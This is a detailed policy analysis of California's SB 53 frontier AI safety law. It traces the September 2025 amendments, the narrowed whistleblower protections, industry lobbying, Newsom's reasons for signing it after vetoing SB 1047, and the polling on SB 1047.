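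In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it already met federal or international ones, such as commitments it had made in Europe. This would have spared developers from reporting the same thing several times, but it would have left California dependent on other governments to set the standard and to notice when a company fell short.

The final bill granted part of what OpenAI's letter requested. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept federal rules in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict and are meant to address catastrophic risk. It has no equivalent provision for European rules. OpenAI's letter may have prompted the clause on federal rules, but Anthropic and the trade groups also preferred a national standard.

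The Public Press reported that Google took no public position. Meta set up a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to resist AI regulation. Republican Assembly member Diane Dixon asked Wiener at a hearing on 11 September why the large platforms had taken no position on his bill. He replied that he could not speak for them.

The companies' trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter after the last amendments. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. According to Mebust, Wiener had held talks with TechNet. The talks seem to have softened the group's tone, but they did not win its support.

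In 2024 opponents had warned that regulation would crush startups. The three associations now complained that SB 53 required too little of small developers, and quoted the working group's warning about small companies like DeepSeek. They also represented large companies that would rather not face duties their smaller competitors escaped. Wiener could not have satisfied both the associations and Chamber of Progress, which had objected to an earlier text because the required safety plans would burden startups.

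The joint letter's argument about secrecy was weaker. It objected to giving the state even a confidential summary of a company's internal risk assessments, because hackers might steal it. The letter also claimed that the working group had warned against this level of disclosure, but the passage it quoted says only that companies should be careful about revealing specific vulnerabilities before they are fixed.

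### What changed, and when

The bill changed twice within a week. The Assembly Appropriations Committee advanced it on 29 August, along with many other bills on its suspense file. The committee's amendments appeared in the text of 2 September, and that day Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento’s To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) reported that the committee had narrowed the bill. The Assembly then rewrote much of it through floor amendments on 5 September.

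The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists 13 changes since July, most of which narrowed the bill. The committee's staff say that Wiener made the changes "to address opposition concerns", but do not date each one. Comparing the analyses of the bill's successive versions gives most of the dates.

| Subject | After the July amendments | Final text | Date of change |
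|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Probably by 2 September |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million | By 2 September |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | By 2 September |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | 5 September |
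| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | 5 September |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | 5 September |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | 5 September |
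| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Between 17 July and 5 September |

The analysis of the 2 September text reuses old wording. It mentions a duty on operators of computing clusters, which belonged to SB 1047, and an unspecified penalty, although the July amendments were supposed to specify one. Its omissions are therefore better evidence of the bill's contents than the wording it repeats from July, which proves little. It copies the list of July amendments almost word for word but leaves out the last two, on audits and enforcement. An Appropriations Committee analysis of 20 August still describes auditing requirements, so the committee probably removed them on 29 August.

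The $10 million penalty is harder to date. The Public Press says it was in the "original draft", but the amount was blank in the bill's early July text. The July amendments probably added the figure, in which case it lasted seven weeks at most.

The Public Press also dates the lower casualty threshold to 5 September, though the analysis of the 2 September text already includes it. The lower threshold made the bill stricter, because a danger to 60 people would now count as catastrophic. Under other September amendments, even developers with less than $500 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The amendments also required large developers to review their safety frameworks every year.

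On balance, though, the bill became much weaker. The working group had called outside assessment essential, but the final text only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. It also omits the July requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model.

The change on stolen weights removed an early warning. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that a stolen model may still have its safeguards, but that a thief with full control of it "can train those away". The danger therefore begins with the theft, and a report made after someone dies comes too late to help. Woodside still supported the bill.

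The confidential summaries are easier to defend. Companies test and use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so some risks appear before the public has heard of a model. A company may also write more frankly for a state office if its competitors won't read the summary. But outside researchers can no longer check these assessments, and the public has to trust that a small state office will notice a bad one.

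Under SB 53, the state can seek a $1 million fine each time a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement. The Public Press calculated that the fine comes to $20,000 per victim in a disaster with 50 victims, which is misleading because the fine is for these violations rather than for the deaths. Still, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company that could have to pay it. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute thought that even a low fine would matter, because without one companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

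A less noticed change limited the bill to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The July version would have required a large developer's framework to cover its smaller models too, unless it explained why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, and his administration took part in the talks before the September amendments. Nobody has reported that the administration asked for this change, but it evidently did not insist on keeping the smaller models in.

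### An engineer and a contractor report a danger

An example shows the effect of the whistleblower amendments. Suppose an engineer who maintains a large developer's payment software learns that the company's next model gives complete instructions for making a deadly virus, and that managers plan to release it anyway. An outside expert the company hired to test the model discovers the same thing. Nobody has been hurt yet, and each tells the Attorney General.

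The July text protected both the engineer and the tester. It covered any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, so the engineer's job did not affect coverage. It also barred the company from using a contract or policy to silence outsiders who worked on such risks. According to the September analysis, contractors had counted as covered employees until the last amendments, which suggests that the tester was also protected against retaliation.

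The final text of SB 53 protects neither the engineer nor the tester. The engineer is not responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the tester is not an employee. The committee's staff point out that the law now leaves out auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws.

| Person reporting | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
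| Engineer outside the safety team | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Outside tester | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Member of the safety team | Protected | Protected, if the danger is specific and substantial |

The engineer may still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. If the company promised in its framework not to release a model like this one, the engineer would be reporting a violation and would probably be protected. If it made no such promise, the release may be dangerous but legal, and the company could fire the engineer for reporting it. The general law, as the staff summarise it, also covers only employees, so it would not protect the tester.

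### The dispute over the narrower protections

The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft. Margaux Ewen, who runs its protection programme, told the Public Press that the network found the narrower scope "concerning" in an industry with so little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns for transparency, was also disappointed, saying that if this was the only AI safety law California would ever pass, it was "nowhere near good enough".

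Rosenberg also said that an employee would need a crystal ball, because the law protected only those who could prove that a risk would cause a certain amount of damage. A table in the Public Press went further, saying that SB 53 does not protect people who speak up before harm occurs. Both overstate the problem. The law covers a safety employee with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, and it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so the employee doesn't have to prove the risk or wait for someone to be harmed. The Public Press seems to have relied on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm. That definition affects what companies must report and which employees the law covers, but not what those employees may report.

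Rosenberg was right that the bar is high. The catastrophic risk clause does not protect a safety employee who thinks a model might kill 40 people, however good the evidence, unless the company is also violating SB 53.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the compromise. He said the sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the frontier developers' worry about their trade secrets. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their companies. SB 53 never protected leaks to the press, where this worry would be reasonable. It protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also exempts reports to the Attorney General from public records requests, so a payment engineer who files one reveals little to a competitor.

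CalChamber and its allies opposed even the narrower version, arguing that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for a single industry. But the Public Press found that federal law already has special whistleblower rules for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and that California has them for health care. All of these rules protect contractors as well as employees, and none requires the danger to be catastrophic.

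The committee's analysis of 11 September lists The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy among the bill's supporters. The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the amendments had come out only late the week before. The list therefore does not show that these groups approved of the final text.

### Who asked for what

Wiener said at the September hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" on the last amendments. Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, also said the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Both statements are in CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Mebust said technology companies, safety experts and academics also took part. The administration's involvement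 was a large change from 2024, when Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his.

Connecting a particular person with a particular clause is much harder. The Public Press asked Wiener about the amendments on 17 September, four days after the final vote, and he said he could not recall many of the details. His staff said they were "unable to answer" written questions. The newspaper then requested the legislature's records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, relying on an exemption that allows but does not require it to withhold such records.

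The best evidence concerns the whistleblower clause. Gandhi said that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic damage and bad publicity that insiders could cause. He was defending the result, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's part in it. Opponents also objected to the clause in writing.

Other changes match requests that companies had already made in writing. CalChamber and its allies complained on 12 July that a company might not know all the facts within the 15 days it had to report an incident, and the final bill lets developers amend a report later. The final bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. This resembles the military exemption that Anthropic requested in 2024 and Wiener refused. Anthropic may have asked again, but Google, OpenAI and xAI had also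 agreed to work with the Defense Department that summer and had the same interest in the exclusion.

There is no comparable record of how the audits were dropped and the penalty lowered. The audits were probably removed in the Appropriations Committee, which makes most of its decisions in private. CalChamber and its allies still called the $1 million penalty excessive. They also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before paying anything, but Wiener did not grant this.

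David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who advised California legislators, had told a US Senate hearing a year earlier that industry lobbyists arrive late in the process and ask legislators to replace each "shall" with a "may" until a bill becomes "meaningless". The timing of the changes to SB 53 fits his description, because the largest cuts came in the last two weeks of the session. But the bill kept meaningful requirements, since large developers must still publish their frameworks and follow them.

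### Was there a costly counteroffensive?

Some accounts of the summer describe a large, expensive industry campaign against AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into a super PAC called Leading the Future. Its best-documented target among state bills was New York's RAISE Act, which the Public Press says the PAC tried to weaken. The newspaper also cites a Rolling Stone report that "the company" had worked to weaken SB 53, but doesn't make clear whether "the company" is Andreessen Horowitz or OpenAI.

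This is weak evidence of a costly campaign against SB 53 in particular. Neither of the Public Press's articles gives a sum that anyone spent on the bill. The committee's list for the September hearing also has only nine registered opponents, all industry associations, while the Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations against SB 1047.

A super PAC could still have influenced the bill without spending anything on it. It pays for election campaigns, so legislators know it might campaign against them after an unfriendly vote. That kind of pressure doesn't show in the bill's text, and it would have affected every AI bill that year. The private talks are a more direct explanation for the September amendments, since participants have said the talks led to them.

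### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August, while the sponsors were negotiating, OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Encode, for documents. It did so as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from converting into a more conventional company. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, another supporter of SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, who had explained the 2024 amendments to SB 1047, was now Encode's general counsel. In October he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of a bill that would regulate it.

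Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He called the broad request for documents about SB 53 standard legal language that lawyers expect to negotiate over, and said OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

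Kwon had a fair point about the brief, because a group that takes sides in a lawsuit can expect questions about its links to the parties. That justifies asking about Musk's money, but it is a poor reason to demand everything a small nonprofit had written about a state safety bill, unless OpenAI had reason to think Musk was behind the campaign for it. Whatever OpenAI intended, Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, had to spend time and legal work on the subpoena in the last weeks of the session, but it still testified for the bill in September. Calvin described the subpoena only after Newsom's decision, so it cannot have affected public opinion before then.

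### The last hearing and the final votes

The floor amendments were so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to its privacy committee on 8 September. The committee held a brief, friendly hearing three days later. CalChamber's representative promised to keep her remarks short and thanked Wiener for his work, and three other trade associations endorsed her comments. A lobbyist for Anthropic registered the company's support for the bill.

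Dixon asked the hardest questions: how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation, and whether criminals would care about following the law. Wiener answered that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction against AI than his "light touch" bill. He also said that developers can design models to be harder to misuse, so a law for developers can hinder criminals who ignore it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that whistleblowers might expose dangers that a company would rather hide, although the bill now protected fewer of them.

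The committee passed the bill 12–1. The Assembly followed on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan. No senator had opposed the May version, but the September bill, even after all the cuts, also required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

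## 29 September 2025: why SB 53 was signed, and whether the earlier defeat helped

On 24 September 2025, the day after SB 53 reached him, Newsom signalled that he would sign it. At Bill Clinton's annual conference in New York, he said he had a bill on his desk that "strikes the right balance". He added that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He did not name the bill, and his office declined to. But a Politico story reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025), *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill*, reported that he also mentioned working with Fei-Fei Li, a leader of the expert panel whose report Wiener had used for SB 53.

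In 2024 Newsom held SB 1047 for 20 days and spoke as if he were still undecided. He probably moved faster this time because his administration had already taken part in talks over the bill's text. He may therefore have decided to sign in August or early September, leaving later appeals little to change. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a letter supporting the bill that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups sent Newsom, apparently on the same day he spoke in New York.

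### What Newsom said when he signed

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave two main reasons for signing the bill. He said his experts had provided "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively", and that California could offer a blueprint because the country had no comprehensive federal policy. He also responded to the companies' complaint about overlapping rules. If the federal government adopted standards at least as strict as SB 53's, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them while keeping the bill's "high bar". He did not mention SB 1047 or his veto of it.

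In Governor Newsom's press release, the panel's three leaders said the law "moves us towards" the principle of "trust but verify", a careful phrase given that the law does not require audits. The release also repeated a figure from Newsom's veto message, that California is home to 32 of the 50 top AI companies. The industry's importance to the state therefore cannot by itself explain why he decided differently.

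### The veto message and the law he signed

Newsom had objected in 2024 that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It drops the condition about training costs but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is an even worse measure of how dangerous a model is. SB 53 doesn't cover a small, specialised model below the threshold, and SB 1047 wouldn't have either. Despite his earlier worry about false security, Newsom wrote that Californians could now have "greater confidence" that companies develop frontier models responsibly.

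The focus on large models therefore probably did not decide the veto. Zvi had argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign. SB 53 is better evidence for this than anything available at the time.

Newsom may still have been sincere. He could reasonably accept a flaw in a law that mostly makes companies publish documents but reject it in one that exposes them to audits and lawsuits. In the meantime, his panel had also decided that a computing threshold might work as a first filter. He may have changed his mind, though he never said so. The law also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, which gives legislators a regular opportunity to change the threshold.

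Newsom's other objections to SB 1047 are more consistent with his signing SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic functions. SB 53 also applies regardless of use, but it sets few standards, so the complaint is much weaker against it. He had also asked for a study of the evidence, which he had received by 2025.

The comparison suggests that Newsom cared more about how much a law demanded than about which models it covered, but it can't show why. A lighter law was better for the state's economy, for his donors and for his friends in the industry, so concern for any of them would explain both the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53.

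### Lighter duties and the experts' report

Three weeks after the signing, Wiener gave his own explanation on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said SB 1047 was a liability law, and "that didn't fly", whereas SB 53 was largely a transparency law. That summer, he had ended one social media message about the expanded bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

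People on both sides of the negotiations described the law as undemanding. Anthropic's Jack Clark praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates" (The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said that companies "are already doing the stuff that we ask them to do", though some were starting to skimp (TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to*). SB 1047 would have made it illegal for a company with no safety policy to train the model. Under SB 53, Wiener told his podcast hosts, such a company would have to say publicly that it had no policy, and he expected the backlash to deter nearly all companies from going without one.

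Wiener also credited the experts. Six days before the signing, Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, asked him for his message to Newsom. Wiener replied, "We heard you," and called the veto message "very comprehensive and thoughtful". He was flattering a governor who had not yet acted on his bill, but the order of events supports his account. He had limited SB 53 to whistleblower protection and CalCompute until the panel finished, and then added several of its recommendations.

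The report's effect on the signing is hard to separate from that of SB 53's lighter duties, because the panel mostly recommended transparency and said little about liability. The governor would have cited the report even if he had already decided to accept a light law.

### How hostile were the companies?

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill*. Meta told Zeff before the signing that the bill was a step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement. OpenAI had asked for federal or European rules to count instead of California's, but its chief strategy officer later said it had not opposed the bill. KQED overstated the industry's support when it reported that other AI developers "got behind" the bill, and Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* overstated the opposition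 when it placed Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents.

The trade associations opposed SB 53. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it. Semafor later wrote that the tech industry "largely opposed" the bill (*California Sen. Wiener on a new AI bill*), which is fair if it means the associations. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so he didn't need the whole industry's consent.

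But the opposition had become less intense. Wiener told Zeff that the large labs that did not support SB 53 were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047, and that startups were less engaged because the bill focused on the largest companies. Much of this change resulted from the bill's lighter duties. Anthropic's endorsement mattered less than it appears, because the company had told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and he still vetoed that bill.

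### Trump and the 2028 election

In New York, Newsom accused David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, of a "let it rip" mindset and called California an "innovator in the absence of federal leadership". Lia Russell, who reported both remarks in the Sacramento Bee (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation*), also noted that the heads of Meta, Google and Amazon had sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration. Their presence there gave a Democratic governor less reason than before to protect them.

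The hostile administration certainly strengthened Newsom's public case for signing SB 53, but it may not have changed his decision, because he had already written in 2024, under President Biden, that California might need to act alone.

Newsom's national ambitions could have pushed him either way. Transformer pointed out before the signing that a law on AI companies might help him present himself in 2028 as willing to take on big technology firms, and that his wife publicly supported AI regulation. The same article quotes Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who thought the opposite pressure was stronger: "He needs money from the tech industry." A light law could satisfy both needs, because Newsom could call it the first of its kind in the country without making any major company angry enough to stop giving.

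### His other decisions that autumn

Newsom's decisions on other technology bills help test these explanations. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, lists the main decisions and his reasons for each veto.

| Bill | What it required | Decision | Newsom's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Signed | "Strikes that balance" |
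| SB 243 | Warnings and suicide-prevention measures for companion chatbots | Signed | A better way to protect children than AB 1064 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Vetoed | Might amount to a total ban for minors |
| SB 7 | Notices and limits when employers use automated systems to manage staff | Vetoed | "Unfocused" notices and overly broad restrictions |
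| SB 771 | Fines for platforms whose algorithms promote content that violates civil rights law | Vetoed | "Premature" |
| AB 93 | Disclosure of data centres' water use | Vetoed | Reluctance to impose "rigid reporting requirements" |
| SB 11 | Warnings on tools that can imitate real people | Vetoed | Doubt that warnings would deter misuse |

Newsom repeated the pattern of SB 1047 and SB 53 within a single month when he vetoed the strict chatbot bill, AB 1064, and signed the mild one, SB 243. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress came to accept SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, whereas they fought SB 53 to the end.

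Light duties did not guarantee Newsom's signature, though. He vetoed AB 93, which would only have required data centres to report their water use, saying he would not impose this without knowing its full effect on businesses. He could have made the same objection to SB 53. Unlike AB 93, however, SB 53 was supported by a report from experts he had chosen, which suggests that the report influenced his decision. But frontier developers were also used to publishing safety documents, and data centres may have had more to lose from revealing their water use.

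Newsom did sign some bills that could cost AI companies money in court. SB 243 lets people sue chatbot companies, and AB 316 stops businesses from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. SB 1047, by contrast, combined liability with audits, a shutdown requirement and limits on release, and nearly the whole industry fought it.

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 counts against the theory that he mainly wanted popularity. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer that he doubted disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more. The magazine wrote that people worried more about jobs and about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves. A governor seeking national popularity therefore had more to gain from signing AB 1064 than from signing SB 53. But Newsom could point to SB 243 instead, so the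 veto did less political damage than it might have.

The federal government had done just as little about chatbots, employment and data centres, yet Newsom vetoed bills on all three, so federal inaction was not enough to make him sign a bill.

Newsom's office had also helped amend both SB 53 and SB 243, according to Lima-Strong's sources in the case of SB 243. By contrast, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that after the veto of AB 1064 it was unclear what changes would satisfy Newsom. He promised to develop a new bill the following year, much as he had promised further work after vetoing SB 1047. This pattern suggests that a bill was fairly safe once his staff had helped write it. Their involvement may have improved a bill's chances, or they may have spent their time only on bills he already wanted.

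Lighter duties were probably necessary for the signature, since nobody has produced evidence that Newsom would have accepted SB 1047's audits and liability a year later. The report and the negotiations explain why this bill succeeded when some other light bills did not. Trump and the next presidential election made signing more attractive, but they explain less of that difference. It was also a good year for Wiener, who said on the podcast that Newsom had, for the first time, signed all of his bills.

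### Did the defeat of SB 1047 help?

Opinions were divided from the start on whether the veto of SB 1047 would help. Less than three weeks later, *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer* (Bailey, 2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a pro-market think tank, predicted that the veto could lead to more pragmatic safety policies. In *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a supporter of the bill feared that there might be no second attempt and that other states would have no law to copy. Both fears proved too pessimistic. Wiener introduced SB 53 about three months after the veto, and New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025, before California had a law.

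Whether the defeat of SB 1047 helped depends on what you compare it with. If Newsom had signed the bill, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier and Wiener would not have needed SB 53. Compared with that outcome, the defeat can look helpful only to someone who preferred a lighter law or who thinks SB 1047 would have failed in practice. It is more plausible that the 2024 campaign helped, compared with no campaign at all. Several of the benefits people credit to the defeat came from the campaign and would have existed even if Newsom had signed.

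The defeat may have helped by educating legislators. Wiener said the fight forced people to discuss what they meant by "smart guardrails". If it had also persuaded legislators, more of them should have voted for SB 53, which was much milder. But the final Senate votes on the two bills were almost the same, and new members may explain the smaller opposition in the Assembly. When his hosts asked how colleagues had come to understand AI, Wiener named several who already knew the subject and did not mention SB 1047. One of them, the former member of Congress Jerry McNerney, joined the Senate only after the veto.

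The industry seems to have learned more from the campaign. Wiener recalled that when he sent his outline to investors and technology executives in 2023, "you could hear a pin drop". He showed a draft of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and some told him it looked reasonable. In 2025 large companies answered him while he could still change the text, as one would expect if they had learned from the first bill to take him seriously. They also had other reasons to pay attention, since states were proposing many more AI bills and OpenAI had by then built up its lobbying staff.

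The coalition partly survived. Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored both bills, the state labour federation supported both, and Economic Security California Action described the signing as the end of a "multi-year campaign". After the veto, a post by supporters, *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist future AI*, urged readers to express their disappointment publicly because policymakers would have "priced in" that reaction when they considered future bills. Newsom did soon look for a way to sign something, but nobody has connected this to the complaints. Wiener called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said that some of his supporters had left him because of it.

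The expert report is the best example of something that required SB 1047's defeat. Newsom announced the panel with his veto, and he would have had much less reason to create it if he had signed the bill. "The governor didn't just veto it," Wiener told a conference in July 2025, the day before he expanded SB 53 (Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025)). Wiener took provisions from the report, Newsom cited it in his signing message, and its leaders endorsed the law. *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader in AI* (2025), from the Economic Security Project, an ally of the sponsors, also presented the law as following from the panel's work. But Newsom could have asked experts for advice without vetoing anything, and his office could have told Wiener in the spring of 2024 what it wanted.

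SB 1047 may also have made its successor look moderate. If so, people should have judged SB 53 against the earlier bill and accepted things they had previously resisted. Many did compare the two bills. EPIC's lawyers called SB 53 "pared down", and Ball told Zeff that it was a "victory for reasonable voices". There is also some evidence that resistance eased. In 2024 OpenAI had wanted California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, but after the signing it said it was "pleased" that the state had created a path towards harmonising its rules with federal ones. However, companies would probably have tolerated a light law even without a harsher one to compare it with, and they had little to gain from attacking a governor who had just signed it.

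The contrast with SB 1047 did little to win over critics who objected in principle. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said SB 53 had "thoughtful provisions" for startups, but complained that it regulated how companies develop AI. He told Reuters that the law's biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead, an objection that a more moderate state bill could not have answered.

### What the defeat cost

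Supporters lost at least a year when SB 1047 was defeated. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the year SB 1047 would have required developers to begin yearly audits.

They also lost the duty of reasonable care and the penalties that enforced it. The link to the defeat is unusually direct here, because Wiener himself said he wrote a different kind of law after liability had not worked. The link is less direct for the audits, which he put back into SB 53 in July 2025 and lost again in that summer's bargaining. The veto may have weakened his position in those talks, but it did not decide the outcome.

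Critics of the final law think these losses left too little. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure is not enough if AI can be catastrophic. It compares SB 53 with the regulation of nuclear power, where governments added inspections, verification and institutional monitoring to physical containment. SB 53 lacks similar checks, though nuclear regulators had a much better idea of what to inspect. Transformer called the law's enforcement more "trust" than "verify", because the state would depend mainly on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company had broken its promises.

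Some liability may return indirectly. Transformer also suggested that courts could use the published safety plans to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A victim's lawyer could then compare a careless developer with its rivals, much as SB 1047 would have instructed courts to do. Such comparisons would help only after a disaster, and a company that feared these lawsuits might write a vaguer plan.

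The veto of SB 1047 may also have taught companies that resistance works. If so, they would probably have fought hard again in 2025 and won more concessions. Wong (2025) reported much of this in the Los Angeles Times article *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS*. Technology companies warned politicians that strict AI rules would drive them out of the state, and activists said the threat appeared to have worked, because some politicians weakened or dropped their proposals. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed that bill's veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025)). The group had just lost, so its account may be biased, but TechNet had run social media advertisements asking the public to demand a veto.

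SB 53 fits this account less well. Companies were quieter about it than about SB 1047, and Transformer reported that they mostly complained in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. Anthropic had shown in 2024 that a company could get changes by asking for them in detail, and the others may have learned as much from that example as from the veto. Threatening to leave California is also an old tactic, so it is hard to attribute its use to one veto.

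### Could a narrower bill have passed in 2024?

If Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024, the defeat gained supporters nothing and delayed them by a year. Part of SB 53 very probably could have passed that year. Wiener called whistleblower protection and CalCompute the "least controversial" parts of SB 1047, and Newsom signed other disclosure laws in 2024, such as AB 2013 on training data.

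It is less certain whether the safety plans and incident reports depended on the earlier defeat. Anthropic had proposed published plans in July 2024, so Wiener did not need an expert panel to think of them. But Anthropic wanted liability alongside them, OpenAI was asking California to stay out of the subject, and Newsom said he would not accept a law without a study of the evidence first. A bill limited to transparency would have answered many of the complaints about cost, but not Newsom's objection. Wiener had little reason to write such a bill in early 2024, when the Senate was about to pass a stronger one by 32 votes to 1 and the governor's office had not told him what it would accept.

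## Polls on the two bills, and whether public opinion mattered

At least nine polls covered SB 1047 between May and September 2024. Eight found majority support, and the exception came from the California Chamber of Commerce. The bill was probably popular, but most of the organisations behind the polls had already taken a side, and support ranged from 28 to 78 per cent depending largely on how the bill was described.

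SB 1047's sponsors commissioned two of the polls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid for the earliest, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced the second, a national poll taken while the bill was on Newsom's desk. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, ran four. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the full questionnaire from its July poll. *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* covers a poll that asked about Anthropic's proposed amendments, and *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* explains that AIPI wrote its last poll with an opponent of the bill. The American Prospect reported the result of AIPI's remaining poll.

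Rosenblatt polled likely voters for the Chamber in August (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). The Latino Community Foundation, which supported the bill, covered AI in a pre-election survey, summarised in *On the Heels of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024). Only USC's *State poll* (2024), by political scientists at three California universities, came from people with no evident stake in the bill.

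| Date (2024) | Pollster | People asked | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 800 likely California voters | Safety tests before release and "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophe | 77% support |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
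| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), for the Chamber | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for startups and companies leaving | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| August | AIPI, reported by The American Prospect | Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments from both sides | 70% support |
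| September | BSP Research, for the Latino Community Foundation | 902 Latino voters in California | SB 1047, in a survey mostly about the election | 75% support |
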